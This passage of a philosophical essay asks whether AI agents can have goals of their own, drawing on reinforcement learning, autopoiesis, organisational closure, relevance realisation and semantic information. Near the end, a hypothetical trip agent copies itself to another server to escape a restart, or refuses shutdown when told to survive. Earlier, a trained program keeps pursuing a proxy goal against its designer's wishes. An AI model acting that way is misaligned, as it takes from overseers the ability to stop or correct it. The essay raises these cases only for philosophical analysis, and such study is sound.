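| Acting for reasons | Has beliefs that can combine with different goals | Reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them | Unclear from its behaviour alone |

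Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. Mythos 5 plans much better than a bacterium. But a bacterium starts acting without a prompt and affects its surroundings without anyone's approval, so on this account neither is more of an agent overall.

### Is the goal only the designer's?

Someone could object that the program in the game seeks the chest only because a designer decided that the chest was worth 10 points. The philosopher Chandra Sripada develops a version of this worry in a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. He imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. Unless it makes a mistake or doesn't know what its actions will bring, it will always choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because its learning uses the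 reward to measure success. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not morally responsible for the bad things it does.

He considers several possible solutions. Putting the agent in a larger world does not change its reward function, and adding randomness only makes it less predictable. A second reward function could determine the first, but somebody would have to set the second. A designer could reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. But another designer could reward it for doing whatever serves its selfish interests, and then its conclusions about morality would not motivate it.

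Sripada's argument is about responsibility, and it assumes that the agent has aims. He says that the reward function establishes what matters for the agent. His argument therefore gives a reason to deny that the agent's deepest goals have an independent origin, or that it could revise them for itself. It gives no reason to deny that those goals guide the agent. He also says that biology may have set people's reward functions, and leaves open whether people are reinforcement learners. If they are, his argument applies to them too, unless it matters whether an agent was designed or evolved.

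The argument is less secure for language models, because a model's goal may not match the reward. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers whether training would leave a system pursuing the goals its developers intended, reward itself, or *proxies*, which are goals that happened to earn reward during training. For example, a program rewarded for opening chests might learn to collect keys if it always found a chest after picking one up. It might then keep collecting keys in a game with no chests, although its designer did not choose that goal.

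Sripada could reply that a standard the designer chose still shaped the program, as he says of machine learning in general. That is true, but it concerns what caused the goal. If the program keeps collecting keys when the designer wants it to stop, it would be odd to say that collecting keys is the designer's goal.

### Can the system recognise its reasons?

Dung objects to Butlin's second claim. He thinks choosing actions by predicting their outcomes counts as goal-directedness but not as acting for reasons. When someone picks up a glass, their brain may compare possible movements in a way they can't notice or reflect on, and nobody would say they had a reason for bending their elbow at exactly that angle. Dung suggests an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them.

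This objection succeeds against the Q-learner. Its estimate of 9 reflects that picking up the key has led to reward, but nothing in the program represents why. The program that searches forward does represent why, since it has the fact that the key leads to the chest, but nothing in it marks this fact as a point in favour of picking up the key.

Whether a machine must be able to reflect on its reasons depends on how much acting for reasons requires. A four-year-old who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits has a reason for moving the chair, though she has probably never thought of it as a reason. Dung's account allows for this, because it treats reflection as sufficient for acting for reasons and leaves open whether it is necessary. Butlin's claim is plausible if the child's kind of action counts, but forward search is not enough if acting for reasons requires being able to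 ask whether a reason is a good one.

Language models can at least describe some of their learned tendencies. *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals* reports that a model fine-tuned on examples of risky choices could say "I take risky options", although none of the examples described that tendency. But people can also describe habits they see no point in, such as biting their nails. To find out whether the model takes risks for a reason, experimenters could remove the benefit it claims they have, as engineers could remove the free breakfast from the trip agent's hotel.

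## Do goals have to begin in keeping oneself alive?

The program that learned to fetch the key found out for itself which steps led to success, but a designer had decided what counted as success. Nobody decides this for a bacterium, which dies if it stops taking in food. Many biologists and philosophers think that goals of one's own come from this need to keep oneself alive. On their view, a system can have intrinsic goals only if its own activity keeps it in existence, which rules out every present computer program.

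### From Kant's trees to autopoiesis

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant pointed out that one wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and that a watch can't replace a missing wheel. A tree, however, grows the leaves that feed it. He used the term *natural purpose* for a thing whose parts produce one another, so that the whole is both cause and effect of itself. He did not claim to know that trees have purposes. According to *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology*, he thought people need both mechanism and purpose to understand living things.

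A cell goes on existing only by constantly replacing its own matter. For this reason, the twentieth-century philosopher Hans Jonas said of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal" (quoted in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, *Defining Agency*, 2009).

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis*, or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes, along with a boundary that holds them together. At first, Maturana and Varela described living things as purposeless machines. Varela drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts about cells only near the end of his life, in an essay with Andreas Weber that returned to Kant and Jonas.

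Barandiaran and colleagues drew on this tradition to define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They derive this definition from three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be the source of its activity, and act according to a norm that it generates itself. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the second condition because the mother is the source of the activity, even though the warmth is good for the kitten. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease fail the third because they come from the person's own body but aren't aimed at anything. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three.

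### What a cell does that a candle flame does not

Later writers explain how a cell sustains itself through *organisational closure*, in which the parts of a system produce and maintain one another. For example, an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up, may help a cell break down sugar. The cell uses the energy from the sugar to repair its membrane and build proteins, including new copies of the enzyme to replace those that fall apart. The membrane keeps the enzymes and sugar close enough together to react. The amounts of enzymes and sugar can vary widely within the limits that allow this cycle to continue. If the cell goes without sugar for long enough, it can no longer make the enzymes it needs to use new sugar.

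This is more than feedback. A thermostat and a heater also affect each other, but neither of them builds the other.

A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the heat turns it into a vapour that burns and gives off more heat. Like the cell, the flame keeps itself going and goes out without fuel, but it makes neither the wick nor the wax. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) groups flames with hurricanes and convection currents, which maintain a pattern without making their own parts. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) adds that the simplest such patterns have no division of labour, since every molecule in a convection current contributes in the same way. They also can't do anything to save themselves, so a tornado disappears when the weather changes.

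Barandiaran doesn't think there is a sharp boundary between living things and everything else. Some thunderstorms have distinct parts that help sustain the whole, and they develop over time. Jaeger and colleagues, by contrast, claim that the boundary is sharp.

### From self-manufacture to intrinsic goals

Their argument for that break has five steps:

1. An organism manufactures and maintains itself.
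2. To continue doing so is therefore its first goal.
3. This goal determines what is good or bad for the organism.
4. Because the organism can perish, it has a motive to pursue what is good for it.
5. A machine does not manufacture itself, so its goals can only come from outside.

Jaeger and colleagues sum up the third step as "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". They say explicitly that a bacterium neither intends anything nor knows what it is doing. But by the way it swims, it treats sugar as good and poison as bad. Its swimming also embodies an expectation about what lies further up the gradient, which can be wrong, since there isn't always food at the top.

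On their account, an algorithm runs only when something outside it starts it, and then works towards a target that somebody else chose. They also make a separate claim about the limits of computation, that a system for which nothing is good or bad cannot pick out what is relevant to it.

### Does self-maintenance create a norm?

A critic could accept that cells make themselves and still deny that they have a goal. A cell that will die without sugar needs sugar to live, but it doesn't follow that the cell ought to live. A soap bubble will burst unless its film stays wet, but nobody thinks that a drying bubble is doing something wrong. Perhaps cells merely tend to persist, and we see only cells with that tendency because those without it have died out.

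Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but an organism can fail to keep itself alive. They call its condition *precariousness*, meaning that it will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. They argue that there are therefore things an organism ought to do for its own sake, and not just according to an observer.

Organisational closure gives the critic a better answer than precariousness alone, which fails because a bubble is precarious too. A cell's membrane contains pumps that control what goes in and out, and the cell could not keep making pumps if its existing ones stopped working. So there is a reasonable sense in which a blocked pump is failing to do what it is there for. The bubble's film isn't there to do anything in this sense, because nothing it does explains why it exists.

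Organisational closure also helps to distinguish goals from states that a system merely ends up in. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, object to theories that treat any state a system reliably reaches as its goal, because animals reliably die and death is not their goal. Defenders of closure can explain the difference, since an animal continues to have a heart only because the heart helps keep it alive, not because of any contribution the heart makes to its death.

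The third step has a further problem. Self-production on its own is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps producing itself or does not. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that this gives no sense in which a hungry living cell is worse off than a well-fed one. He solved this by requiring the system to regulate itself in response to its condition, which is why the definition he later wrote with Barandiaran and Rohde includes the word "adaptively". A bacterium that changes course as sugar runs low, long before it starves, is responding to a difference between better and worse.

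So the argument does establish a standard of success that no designer imposed, which the thermostat lacks. But a heart can fail by the same kind of standard. Someone who thinks that nothing can matter to a thing without feelings will accept the standard and still deny that meeting it matters to the bacterium.

### Goals that do nothing for survival

The antechinus is a small Australian marsupial. In the breeding season the males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding in the gut, and they die soon afterwards. Males that researchers keep away from females live longer. A male antechinus is plainly trying to mate, yet mating is about the worst thing he could do if the right thing for an animal to do is whatever keeps it alive.

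One answer is that mating maintains the father's organisation, which survives in his offspring even though he dies. Jaeger and colleagues say that a living system must also pass its organisation on to its offspring if it is to evolve. But then it is the lineage that maintains itself, and it becomes unclear why mating should be the individual male's goal. DiFrisco and Gawne explain it more simply, saying that natural selection favoured males that left more offspring, however much mating harmed them.

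People's goals are often even further from survival. A hunger striker risks death for a cause, and spending every evening on chess problems doesn't help anyone stay alive. Barandiaran and colleagues deal with such cases by allowing that norms need not concern survival and can also belong to psychological or cultural patterns that sustain themselves. Smoking shows how that might work. Each cigarette helps maintain the craving that leads to the next, so the habit keeps itself going while it damages the body it depends on.

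This makes the theory much more believable, but it also makes it harder to exclude machines. If a habit can generate norms because it sustains itself, we have to ask whether a pattern of activity in a computer could do the same. A defender of the theory could reply that a habit needs a living body. Every habit we know of depends on one, but that doesn't explain why a computer could never support a habit.

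The philosopher Alex Djedovic, who later worked with Jaeger on the 2024 paper, devoted a chapter of his thesis, *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (2020), to the organisational account and its limits. He describes agents by their goals, the actions available to them and their *affordances*, the opportunities their surroundings offer. Jaeger and colleagues treat staying alive as only the first goal, and think that organisms develop others as they deal with their surroundings. On this reading, goals have to *begin* in self-maintenance but don't have to serve it. For example, a man may learn to cook because he is hungry and later give dinner parties for fun.

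The weaker claim fits the facts better. But the dinner party is presumably his goal tonight because of something about him tonight, such as how much he wants it to go well. If so, defenders of the theory still have to explain why nothing could have that feature without starting from hunger.

### Why should fragility matter?

Jaeger and colleagues think a system has no reason to act unless it can perish, or at least suffer strain or damage. Suppose a mother becomes invulnerable overnight. She no longer has much reason to wear a seat belt, but she still wants her sick daughter to recover. So caring about something does not depend on being vulnerable at the time.

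They could reply that the mother was still mortal when she came to love her daughter, and that a being that had never been vulnerable would never have begun to care about anything. Perhaps nothing could make a difference to such a being, but the daughter's recovery makes a difference to the mother without affecting whether the mother survives. Insisting that a being must start with a concern for its own existence assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

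Fragility is not enough for having goals either. An ice sculpture is fragile, and so is a phone that will shut down unless someone charges it. The defenders would agree, because they think precariousness matters only when combined with self-production. A phone depends on its owner to keep it going, whereas a cell survives only through its own activity.

This suggests a more modest use for fragility, which is to help us identify whose success or failure is at issue. An expensive fare was not clearly bad *for* the trip agent, but if the bacterium swims the wrong way, it starves itself. That is a good reason to regard the goal as the bacterium's, but it doesn't show that a goal can't belong to a system in some other way.

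### Does biology need the idea of agency?

DiFrisco and Gawne object to treating organisms as agents with a capacity for goal-directed self-determination that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this idea could advance experimental research. Saying that a wound closes because the organism has the goal of healing does not predict when healing will fail, as it does in some tumours. A biologist who wants to know why it fails has to study the signals between cells. No one can test whether "the organism as a whole" caused the healing, because every experiment on the whole organism changes some of its parts.

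They are less critical of work on organisational closure. They accept that the parts of a cell depend on one another and together maintain the cell, but they think biologists can say all this without mentioning agency. This objection threatens the theory less than it might seem to, because it leaves the facts about closure in place, but it makes the theory depend more on the inference from those facts to goals.

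In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball replied that they had made a category error, because agency is something for biologists to explain rather than a rival to their explanations. We can describe photosynthesis as the absorption of light and the transfer of electrons, he points out, but nobody thinks this makes it an empty idea. He also argues that natural selection gives organisms their goals but doesn't explain how they pursue them. We can use evolution to explain why foxes chase hares, but not to predict whether a tired fox will give up on a particular hare. Ball thinks a theory of agency could explain how an animal prioritizes its goals and help show what a robot would need to be a genuine agent.

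Ball is right that a phenomenon can be real even when we know its mechanism. However, his reply mostly lists questions that a theory of agency might answer, while DiFrisco and Gawne asked for research that such a theory has made possible. His defence also gives little support to Jaeger and colleagues, because he thinks agency is open to ordinary mechanistic study and that evolution introduces goals, whereas they trace the first goal to self-manufacture and think no algorithmic model could capture it completely.

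Others look for a middle position. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, judge goal-based explanations by their usefulness. Such explanations can be shorter than a step-by-step account and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they risk leaving things out. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, requires a scientific account of agency to find a place for agency among the causes in the world and to show that explanations cannot do without it. Organisational closure does well on the first requirement, since biologists can trace which parts of a cell maintain which others, but DiFrisco and Gawne think it fails the second.

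### Artificial cells and vulnerable robots

Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would not rule out people making something with its own goals. Jaeger and colleagues use "machines" to mean physical systems that carry out algorithms. Barandiaran and colleagues say their definition is not restricted to living organisms, and point to work on laboratory protocells, simple chemical systems with some of the features of a cell. If chemists built a protocell that fed and repaired itself, its continued existence would be its own goal on this theory, even though the chemists had designed it, because what matters is how the system keeps itself going.

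In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of a simulated cell, in which particles moved around a grid. A catalyst turned some particles into links, which joined into a membrane around the catalyst. Links sometimes decayed, and new ones could fill the gaps. The model showed how a boundary and the process inside it could depend on each other. But if the membrane broke for good, the computer would go on calculating as before, because it didn't need the membrane to keep running.

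In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued that an artificial agent can have a perspective of its own only if it generates its own identity as a system and regulates its interactions with the world to stay within the limits required for its survival. They thought that giving a program a body with sensors and motors wasn't enough, though many roboticists had hoped it would be.

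Engineers have found the second requirement easier to imitate than the first. In a simulation from 2000, Di Paolo bred robots that steered towards a light. The connections between their artificial neurons changed only when a neuron became too active or not active enough. He then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, which made them turn away from the light. Many eventually learned to approach it again, although he had not bred them to cope with the swap. The robots were regulating something inside themselves, but Di Paolo had chosen the safe range. A robot whose neurons stayed outside that range would have stayed intact.

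In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that face real danger. The robots would be made of soft materials full of sensors, so that each could monitor its own easily damaged body and act to keep it safe. They hoped that such a machine might develop something like feelings. With Hartmut Neven, they tried a simpler version in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Their networks sorted pictures of handwritten digits, and each network's answers raised or lowered its own learning rate, so a mistake could affect how well it worked afterwards. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which digit, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the changes were most frequent.

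That result suggests that vulnerability can be useful to a learning system, but it doesn't show that anything matters to the system. The researchers chose which digits would help or harm the network, much as a designer chooses a reward. A soft robot would be a more interesting case, because a tear in its skin would damage it whatever its designers had decided. Because it could be damaged, it would meet the condition that Jaeger and colleagues place on motivation, but it would not meet their condition of self-manufacture, because it would not make its own skin. Their theory treats the two conditions together, so a robot that met only one would force the theory's defenders to say which one an agent needs in order to have goals of its own.

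Barandiaran notes that robots currently need people for both their design and their continued existence. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, says that programming can give a robot only "pseudo-agency", because the designer imposes the goal. He leaves open whether people could one day design real agency.

Barandiaran also counts human organisations among the wholes that sustain themselves, which suggests another way the trip agent might have goals. Its bookings earn fees, which the company spends on the electricity and new disks that keep the agent running. The agent would then be part of a self-maintaining system, as an enzyme is part of a cell. But this would give the agent only a function within the company, and the goal of continuing to exist would be the company's.

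### Staying switched on to finish a job

A machine can also act to preserve itself without maintaining itself the way a cell does. Suppose the trip agent learns that technicians will restart its server in ten minutes, and copies its record to another machine so it can finish booking the hotel. It has protected its own operation, but only as a means to the booking. Almost any task gives an agent some reason to keep running until the task is complete.

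Changing the task could show whether an agent preserves itself only for the sake of the booking. If the hotel would release the room only after the agent had shut down, such an agent would shut down. A bacterium has no further task of this kind, and its self-maintenance is not a strategy it could drop for a better one.

A designer could instead make survival the agent's final goal by instructing it to keep itself running whatever happens. The agent would then refuse to shut down even if doing so would get the hotel booked, and it might look as determined to survive as any animal. But the designer would have assigned it that goal, and its servers would still depend on technicians. By the standards of Jaeger and colleagues, the goal would be extrinsic, like the goal of booking a room in Lisbon.

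So a machine's resistance to being switched off is poor evidence that it has an intrinsic goal, and the antechinus shows that willingness to be switched off is not good evidence against one. Someone who accepts the biological theory has to look instead at what keeps the system in existence, which for the trip agent is a maintenance contract.

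## Does relevance depend on an agent's purposes, and can a program work it out?

Jaeger and colleagues think that only a system for which things can be good or bad can tell what is relevant to it, and that no algorithm could do this completely. When the trip agent chooses a hotel, it could consider the price, the distance from the airport, the number of letters in the manager's name and indefinitely many other things. The *problem of relevance* is how an agent picks out the few that matter to what it is doing.

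### Dennett's three robots

Researchers first met a version of this problem in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to make programs reason logically about actions. They found that a program must be told what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If a robot moves a box, the program must also be told that the walls stay the same colour and the door stays shut, and it is impractical to write a separate rule for everything that stays the same. They called this the *frame problem*. Logicians have since found workable ways to give a program a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

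Dennett thought there was a larger problem behind it, which he illustrated with a story in "Cognitive Wheels" (1984). A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

The designers build another robot that works out the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. So they build one to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. This robot sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant, and then it blows up too.

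The last robot fails because it has to examine each irrelevant consequence before ignoring it. A person in the same position would never think about the walls. Dennett thought the designers had run into a real question about how any mind works, which philosophers had overlooked because people solve the problem without noticing. He did not conclude that machines could never solve it.

### Relevant to a task, or relevant for someone?

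The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already given a reason to expect such failures in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that things matter to people from the start because people have bodies, needs and concerns. He denied that they begin with neutral facts and then calculate which ones matter. Someone betting on a horse race normally considers the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Nobody could list all such facts beforehand, yet a gambler who hears about one of them can see that it affects the bet.

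Dreyfus was right that relevance depends on what someone is trying to do. The colour of a hotel is irrelevant to most travellers, but not to one who has agreed to meet a friend at "the yellow hotel". Relevance also depends on the agent's body. Jaeger and colleagues compare a porpoise with a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs. Both live in water, but at the paramecium's size water behaves like syrup, so the paramecium has to drill its way through. The stickiness hardly affects the porpoise, which needs a body shape that lets water flow past it.

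The claim that relevance depends on having needs is harder to support. A fact can be relevant *to* a task or relevant *for* someone. A clerk who doesn't care whether a stranger enjoys Lisbon can still see that a rail strike is relevant to the stranger's trip. Jaeger and colleagues say that if you want nothing, you cannot realise what is relevant for you. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that a system without wants cannot find what is relevant to a task it was given. Dreyfus could answer that the clerk learned to notice strikes during a life in which missing a train mattered to him. But that describes how people acquire the skill and leaves open whether it can be acquired in other ways.

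Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, argue that a program can have the second sort of relevance too. They define something as meaningful to a system if it bears on the system's goals, given the system's abilities and environment, and if the system recognises this. They built a program that starts with no notion of its own goals. It observes its own behaviour, infers what goals that behaviour could serve, and records which facts contributed to reaching them. For example, a program that stacks blocks could learn that the top of one block had to be clear before it could put another there.

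They call the result a "cold" concern, because the program has information about what matters to its goals but feels nothing. They also accept that the goals it discovers may not drive its behaviour and may only be its way of interpreting itself. In effect, the program takes Dennett's intentional stance towards itself. This is enough for it to keep track of relevance, but someone who thinks that nothing can matter without feeling will say that a cold concern isn't a concern. In reply to the more biological objection, Botelho and colleagues argue that bacteria also follow rules, since physical forces and a bacterium's state determine what it does. If following rules prevents a program from having concerns, it prevents a bacterium from having them too.

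### Relevance as a balance between strategies

In a 2012 paper, *Relevance realization and the emerging framework in cognitive science*, John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards proposed that no theory could specify which features are relevant in general. They compared relevance with evolutionary fitness. Thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic but harms it in the desert, and no trait makes an animal fit everywhere. Biologists do not need a list of fit traits because they can explain how populations come to fit their surroundings. Vervaeke and colleagues thought that cognitive science should likewise look for the process, which they called *relevance realisation*, by which an agent keeps adjusting what it attends to.

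They suggested that it works by *opponent processing*, in which opposing strategies hold each other in check. For example, one branch of the human nervous system speeds up the heart and another slows it down, and the balance between them suits the heart rate to the situation. An agent searching for something has to balance exploring new places against exploiting those it already knows. It also has to balance concentrating on one thing against watching for others, and being efficient against being able to cope when something goes wrong.

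The trip agent faces such a choice when it finds a fare of 180 euros. If it keeps looking, it may find a cheaper one, but this one may sell out. The number of seats left matters a great deal if there are only three and the agent still has a dozen airlines to check, but it hardly matters if there are a hundred. The agent never has to work out whether seat numbers are relevant in general, because their importance follows from the choice between searching and booking.

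Nothing in this account obviously prevents a program from doing the same. Reinforcement learning programs routinely trade off exploration against exploitation. Jaeger and colleagues, who include Vervaeke, acknowledge that the earlier account treats the allocation of effort as an algorithmic process. But they object that it assumes an agent that already has goals, and they ask where those goals come from. They give the organisational answer that living things get their first goal from having to maintain themselves.

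### Which information helps a system to survive?

If relevance begins with survival, it should be measurable. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a way to measure it. Information theory measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this kind of information *syntactic information*, because the measure ignores whether it means anything to anyone. They define *semantic information* as the part of a system's syntactic information about its surroundings that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing.

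To find out whether some information is necessary, we imagine scrambling it, so that the system's states no longer match its surroundings, and then see how the system fares:

value of the information = viability with the information intact − viability with it scrambled

Here *viability* means the extent to which the system still exists after some chosen time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly measure it by how low the system's entropy is, since only a tiny proportion of the possible arrangements of a cell's atoms would be alive. They also allow a simpler measure, the probability that the system can still maintain itself.

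Suppose a bacterium has a 0.9 probability of surviving the day when its sensing works. If we scramble its sensing, it still swims and tumbles, but no longer in response to the sugar, and its probability of surviving falls to 0.4. The value of the information is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A mutant that senses the sugar correctly but swims away from it might have only a 0.1 probability of surviving. Scrambling its sensing would raise this to 0.4, so the value is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret such negative values as cases where information misleads the system that has it.

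The value doesn't measure how much of the information matters. Suppose the bacterium's receptors carry three bits, one about where the sugar is and two about a harmless dye. If we scramble the two bits about the dye, the bacterium survives as often as before. The amount of semantic information is the least we could leave unscrambled without changing the bacterium's chance of survival. Here, that is one bit.

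Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculated this for a simulated agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to 2.32 bits of information. But it can reach the food without moving if the food is in the middle place or either of the places next to it, so it doesn't need to distinguish between those three, and only 1.37 of the bits are semantic. The differences between those three places are irrelevant because of where the agent is and what it can reach, so no programmer has to mark them as irrelevant.

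The measure also separates things that use information to last from those that last without it. If we moved rocks to different fields, they would be no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane needs warm water, but if we moved it to another patch of warm sea, it would blow much as before. But if we moved a bird that had hidden its winter food to another forest, its memory of where the food is would no longer match its surroundings, and it would be more likely to starve.

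### Whose survival, and over what time?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert hope to show what is meaningful to a system itself, rather than what is useful for a goal a scientist assigned to it, but they admit that the scientist still chooses the measure of viability, the system's boundary and the timescale. They defend measuring viability by continued existence on the grounds that this measure applies to anything from a rock to a galaxy, and that continuing to exist is necessary for almost any other goal. For the boundary and the timescale, they suggest choosing those that maximize the amount of semantic information.

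These choices matter a great deal for the trip agent. If we scramble its search results so that each price belongs to a random flight, its bookings will be useless, but an hour later the server will be running as well as ever. Over that hour, the information about fares has no value for the agent's existence. Over a year, it might have some value, because angry customers might lead the company to shut the agent down. Much of what keeps the agent going is information that other systems have about it, such as the technicians' software that monitors the server. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a similar arrangement in an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin.

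The measure gives a stranger result for the male antechinus, who shortens his life by mating. Information about where the females are helps him mate and therefore makes him more likely to die. The information has negative value, as it does for the bacterium that swims away from sugar. But the antechinus isn't making a mistake, and the females' location is plainly relevant to what he is doing. We could measure his success in mating instead of his survival, but then we would be choosing his goal from outside. So the definition gives a clear account of what is relevant to staying in existence, which is only part of what is relevant to an agent.

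It doesn't confine even that part to living things. A robot lawnmower that senses the edge of a pond is much less likely to fall in and be ruined than one whose sensor gives random readings. The lawnmower didn't make itself and can't repair itself, but if we count an intact lawnmower as viable, it has semantic information about the pond. A defender of organisational closure would have to say that survival doesn't matter to the lawnmower, and the measure can't show whether that is true.

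Naidoo proposes semantic information as a marker of agency that people could measure without first deciding whether a machine is conscious, and hopes to grade AI systems by both this measure and their range of responses. Naidoo prefers to base the measure on *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Mutual information captures relationships of any shape. Correlation would be a poor basis because it captures only straight-line relationships.

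But mutual information alone can't be the marker. A security camera has a lot of mutual information about the street, but none of it affects the camera. Information becomes semantic only when we specify what it is useful for. If we use survival, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert do, the trip agent scores very low over an hour, even though it can respond to cancelled flights, full hotels and changed budgets. If we use success in booking the trip, it scores well, but that goal came from the traveller. Naidoo's two ways of grading would therefore give the trip agent different grades unless someone first decided which goal counted.

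### The argument that no algorithm can do it

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method starts with a list of the possible states of the system and its environment. Jaeger and colleagues think the real difficulty comes before anyone can draw up such a list. They call a situation in which every feature, action and measure of success is already specified a *small world*. A chessboard is a small world, whereas an organism lives in a *large world*, in which nobody has done this work for it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

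1. An algorithm can solve a problem only within a frame that specifies what it may consider, what it may do and what counts as success.
2. In a large world, nobody can list in advance all the features that might be relevant.
3. Relevant features share no common property, so no general rule can pick them out.
4. If an algorithm treats the choice of a frame as another problem, it needs a further frame to solve that problem, and so on without end.
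5. So no algorithm can completely realise relevance in a large world.
6. Organisms do realise relevance in a large world.
7. So what organisms do is not just the running of an algorithm.

They add that rules of thumb do not help. "Book early for August" is a good rule, but to use it an agent has to recognise that its situation is one the rule covers, so it must already have picked out the situation's relevant features.

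Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can mimic the process of working out what is relevant, perhaps well, but they deny that an algorithm could capture all of it. They therefore compare their argument with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in mathematics.

### Can a system learn what no one can list?

Surely nobody can list the relevant features, but a system can respond to them without a list. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, yet there is no end to the things its pictures could show. AlexNet learned to recognise pandas without anyone telling it which features to look for. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that somebody chose the camera, just as somebody chose the block-stacking program's vocabulary for describing its world. But a bacterium's receptors are also fixed for its lifetime. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that its behaviour has very little flexibility, and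 that only evolution can give its descendants new ways of anticipating what will happen.

Learning doesn't require a common property either. Junk emails have no single feature that sets them apart, and senders keep inventing new kinds, yet filters learn to catch most of them. Besides, relevant features do share a property, since they all affect whether the agent succeeds. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition expresses this as a formula. It doesn't specify where an agent should look, but an agent can learn by trial and error to respond to such features without having the formula.

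The regress of frames begins only if an agent has to choose each frame by reasoning within another, as Dennett's last robot did. A bacterium doesn't have to, because natural selection shaped what it responds to. Jaeger and colleagues themselves explain its sense of good and bad by countless generations of trial and error. Training can stop the regress for a machine in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a programmer still supplied the frame for the training, if only indirectly. This may be true, but it distinguishes the machine from the bacterium only by who or what set up the process. It doesn't show that the process can't be an algorithm, which was the point of their argument.

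The argument's weakest step is from the fifth and sixth statements to the seventh. Neither algorithms nor organisms realise relevance *completely*. People miss clues that would have solved their problems, and bacteria swim into poisons they cannot detect. Jaeger and colleagues say that for any limited being "there always remains some semantic residue" that it cannot define. If organisms only have to do well enough, an algorithm might also do well enough, so it doesn't follow that organisms do something no algorithm could do.

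They could reply that organisms are open-ended and programs are not. An organism's actions change what its surroundings offer, which gives it new goals and leads to new actions, and nobody could list all the possibilities in advance. This describes evolution well, and perhaps human lives. But a program can also change its surroundings and respond to the result, and a language-model agent can write itself new tools. Those tools will all be strings of characters from a fixed alphabet, but every novel is too, so a fixed alphabet doesn't rule out open-endedness.

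### Gödel and Rosen

Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and has axioms a computer could list, then there is some statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Jaeger and colleagues ask why we should be surprised that the world can't be completely formalised if even mathematics can't be. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't prove anything about relevance.

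To get one, they would have to define what it is to realise relevance correctly and show how to construct, for any algorithm, a situation that it gets wrong. That might be possible, since someone who knew exactly what a program ignored could make its success depend on that. But the same could be done with a bacterium, so such a proof would apply to organisms as well. Also, computers can prove a great many theorems despite Gödel's theorem, and an incompleteness result about relevance could similarly leave them able to find most of what matters.

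The other support comes from Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who tried to describe life mathematically. Rosen held that every component of a living cell that makes something is itself made by another component of the same cell. He called this version of organisational closure being *closed to efficient causation*. We can't describe such a system by starting with an independent part, because the parts define one another in a circle. Rosen concluded that no computer model could capture a living system completely. Jaeger and colleagues call this a conjecture but also say that he showed it rigorously. If he was right, computation can't completely capture at least one kind of physical process, the kind they think makes relevance possible.

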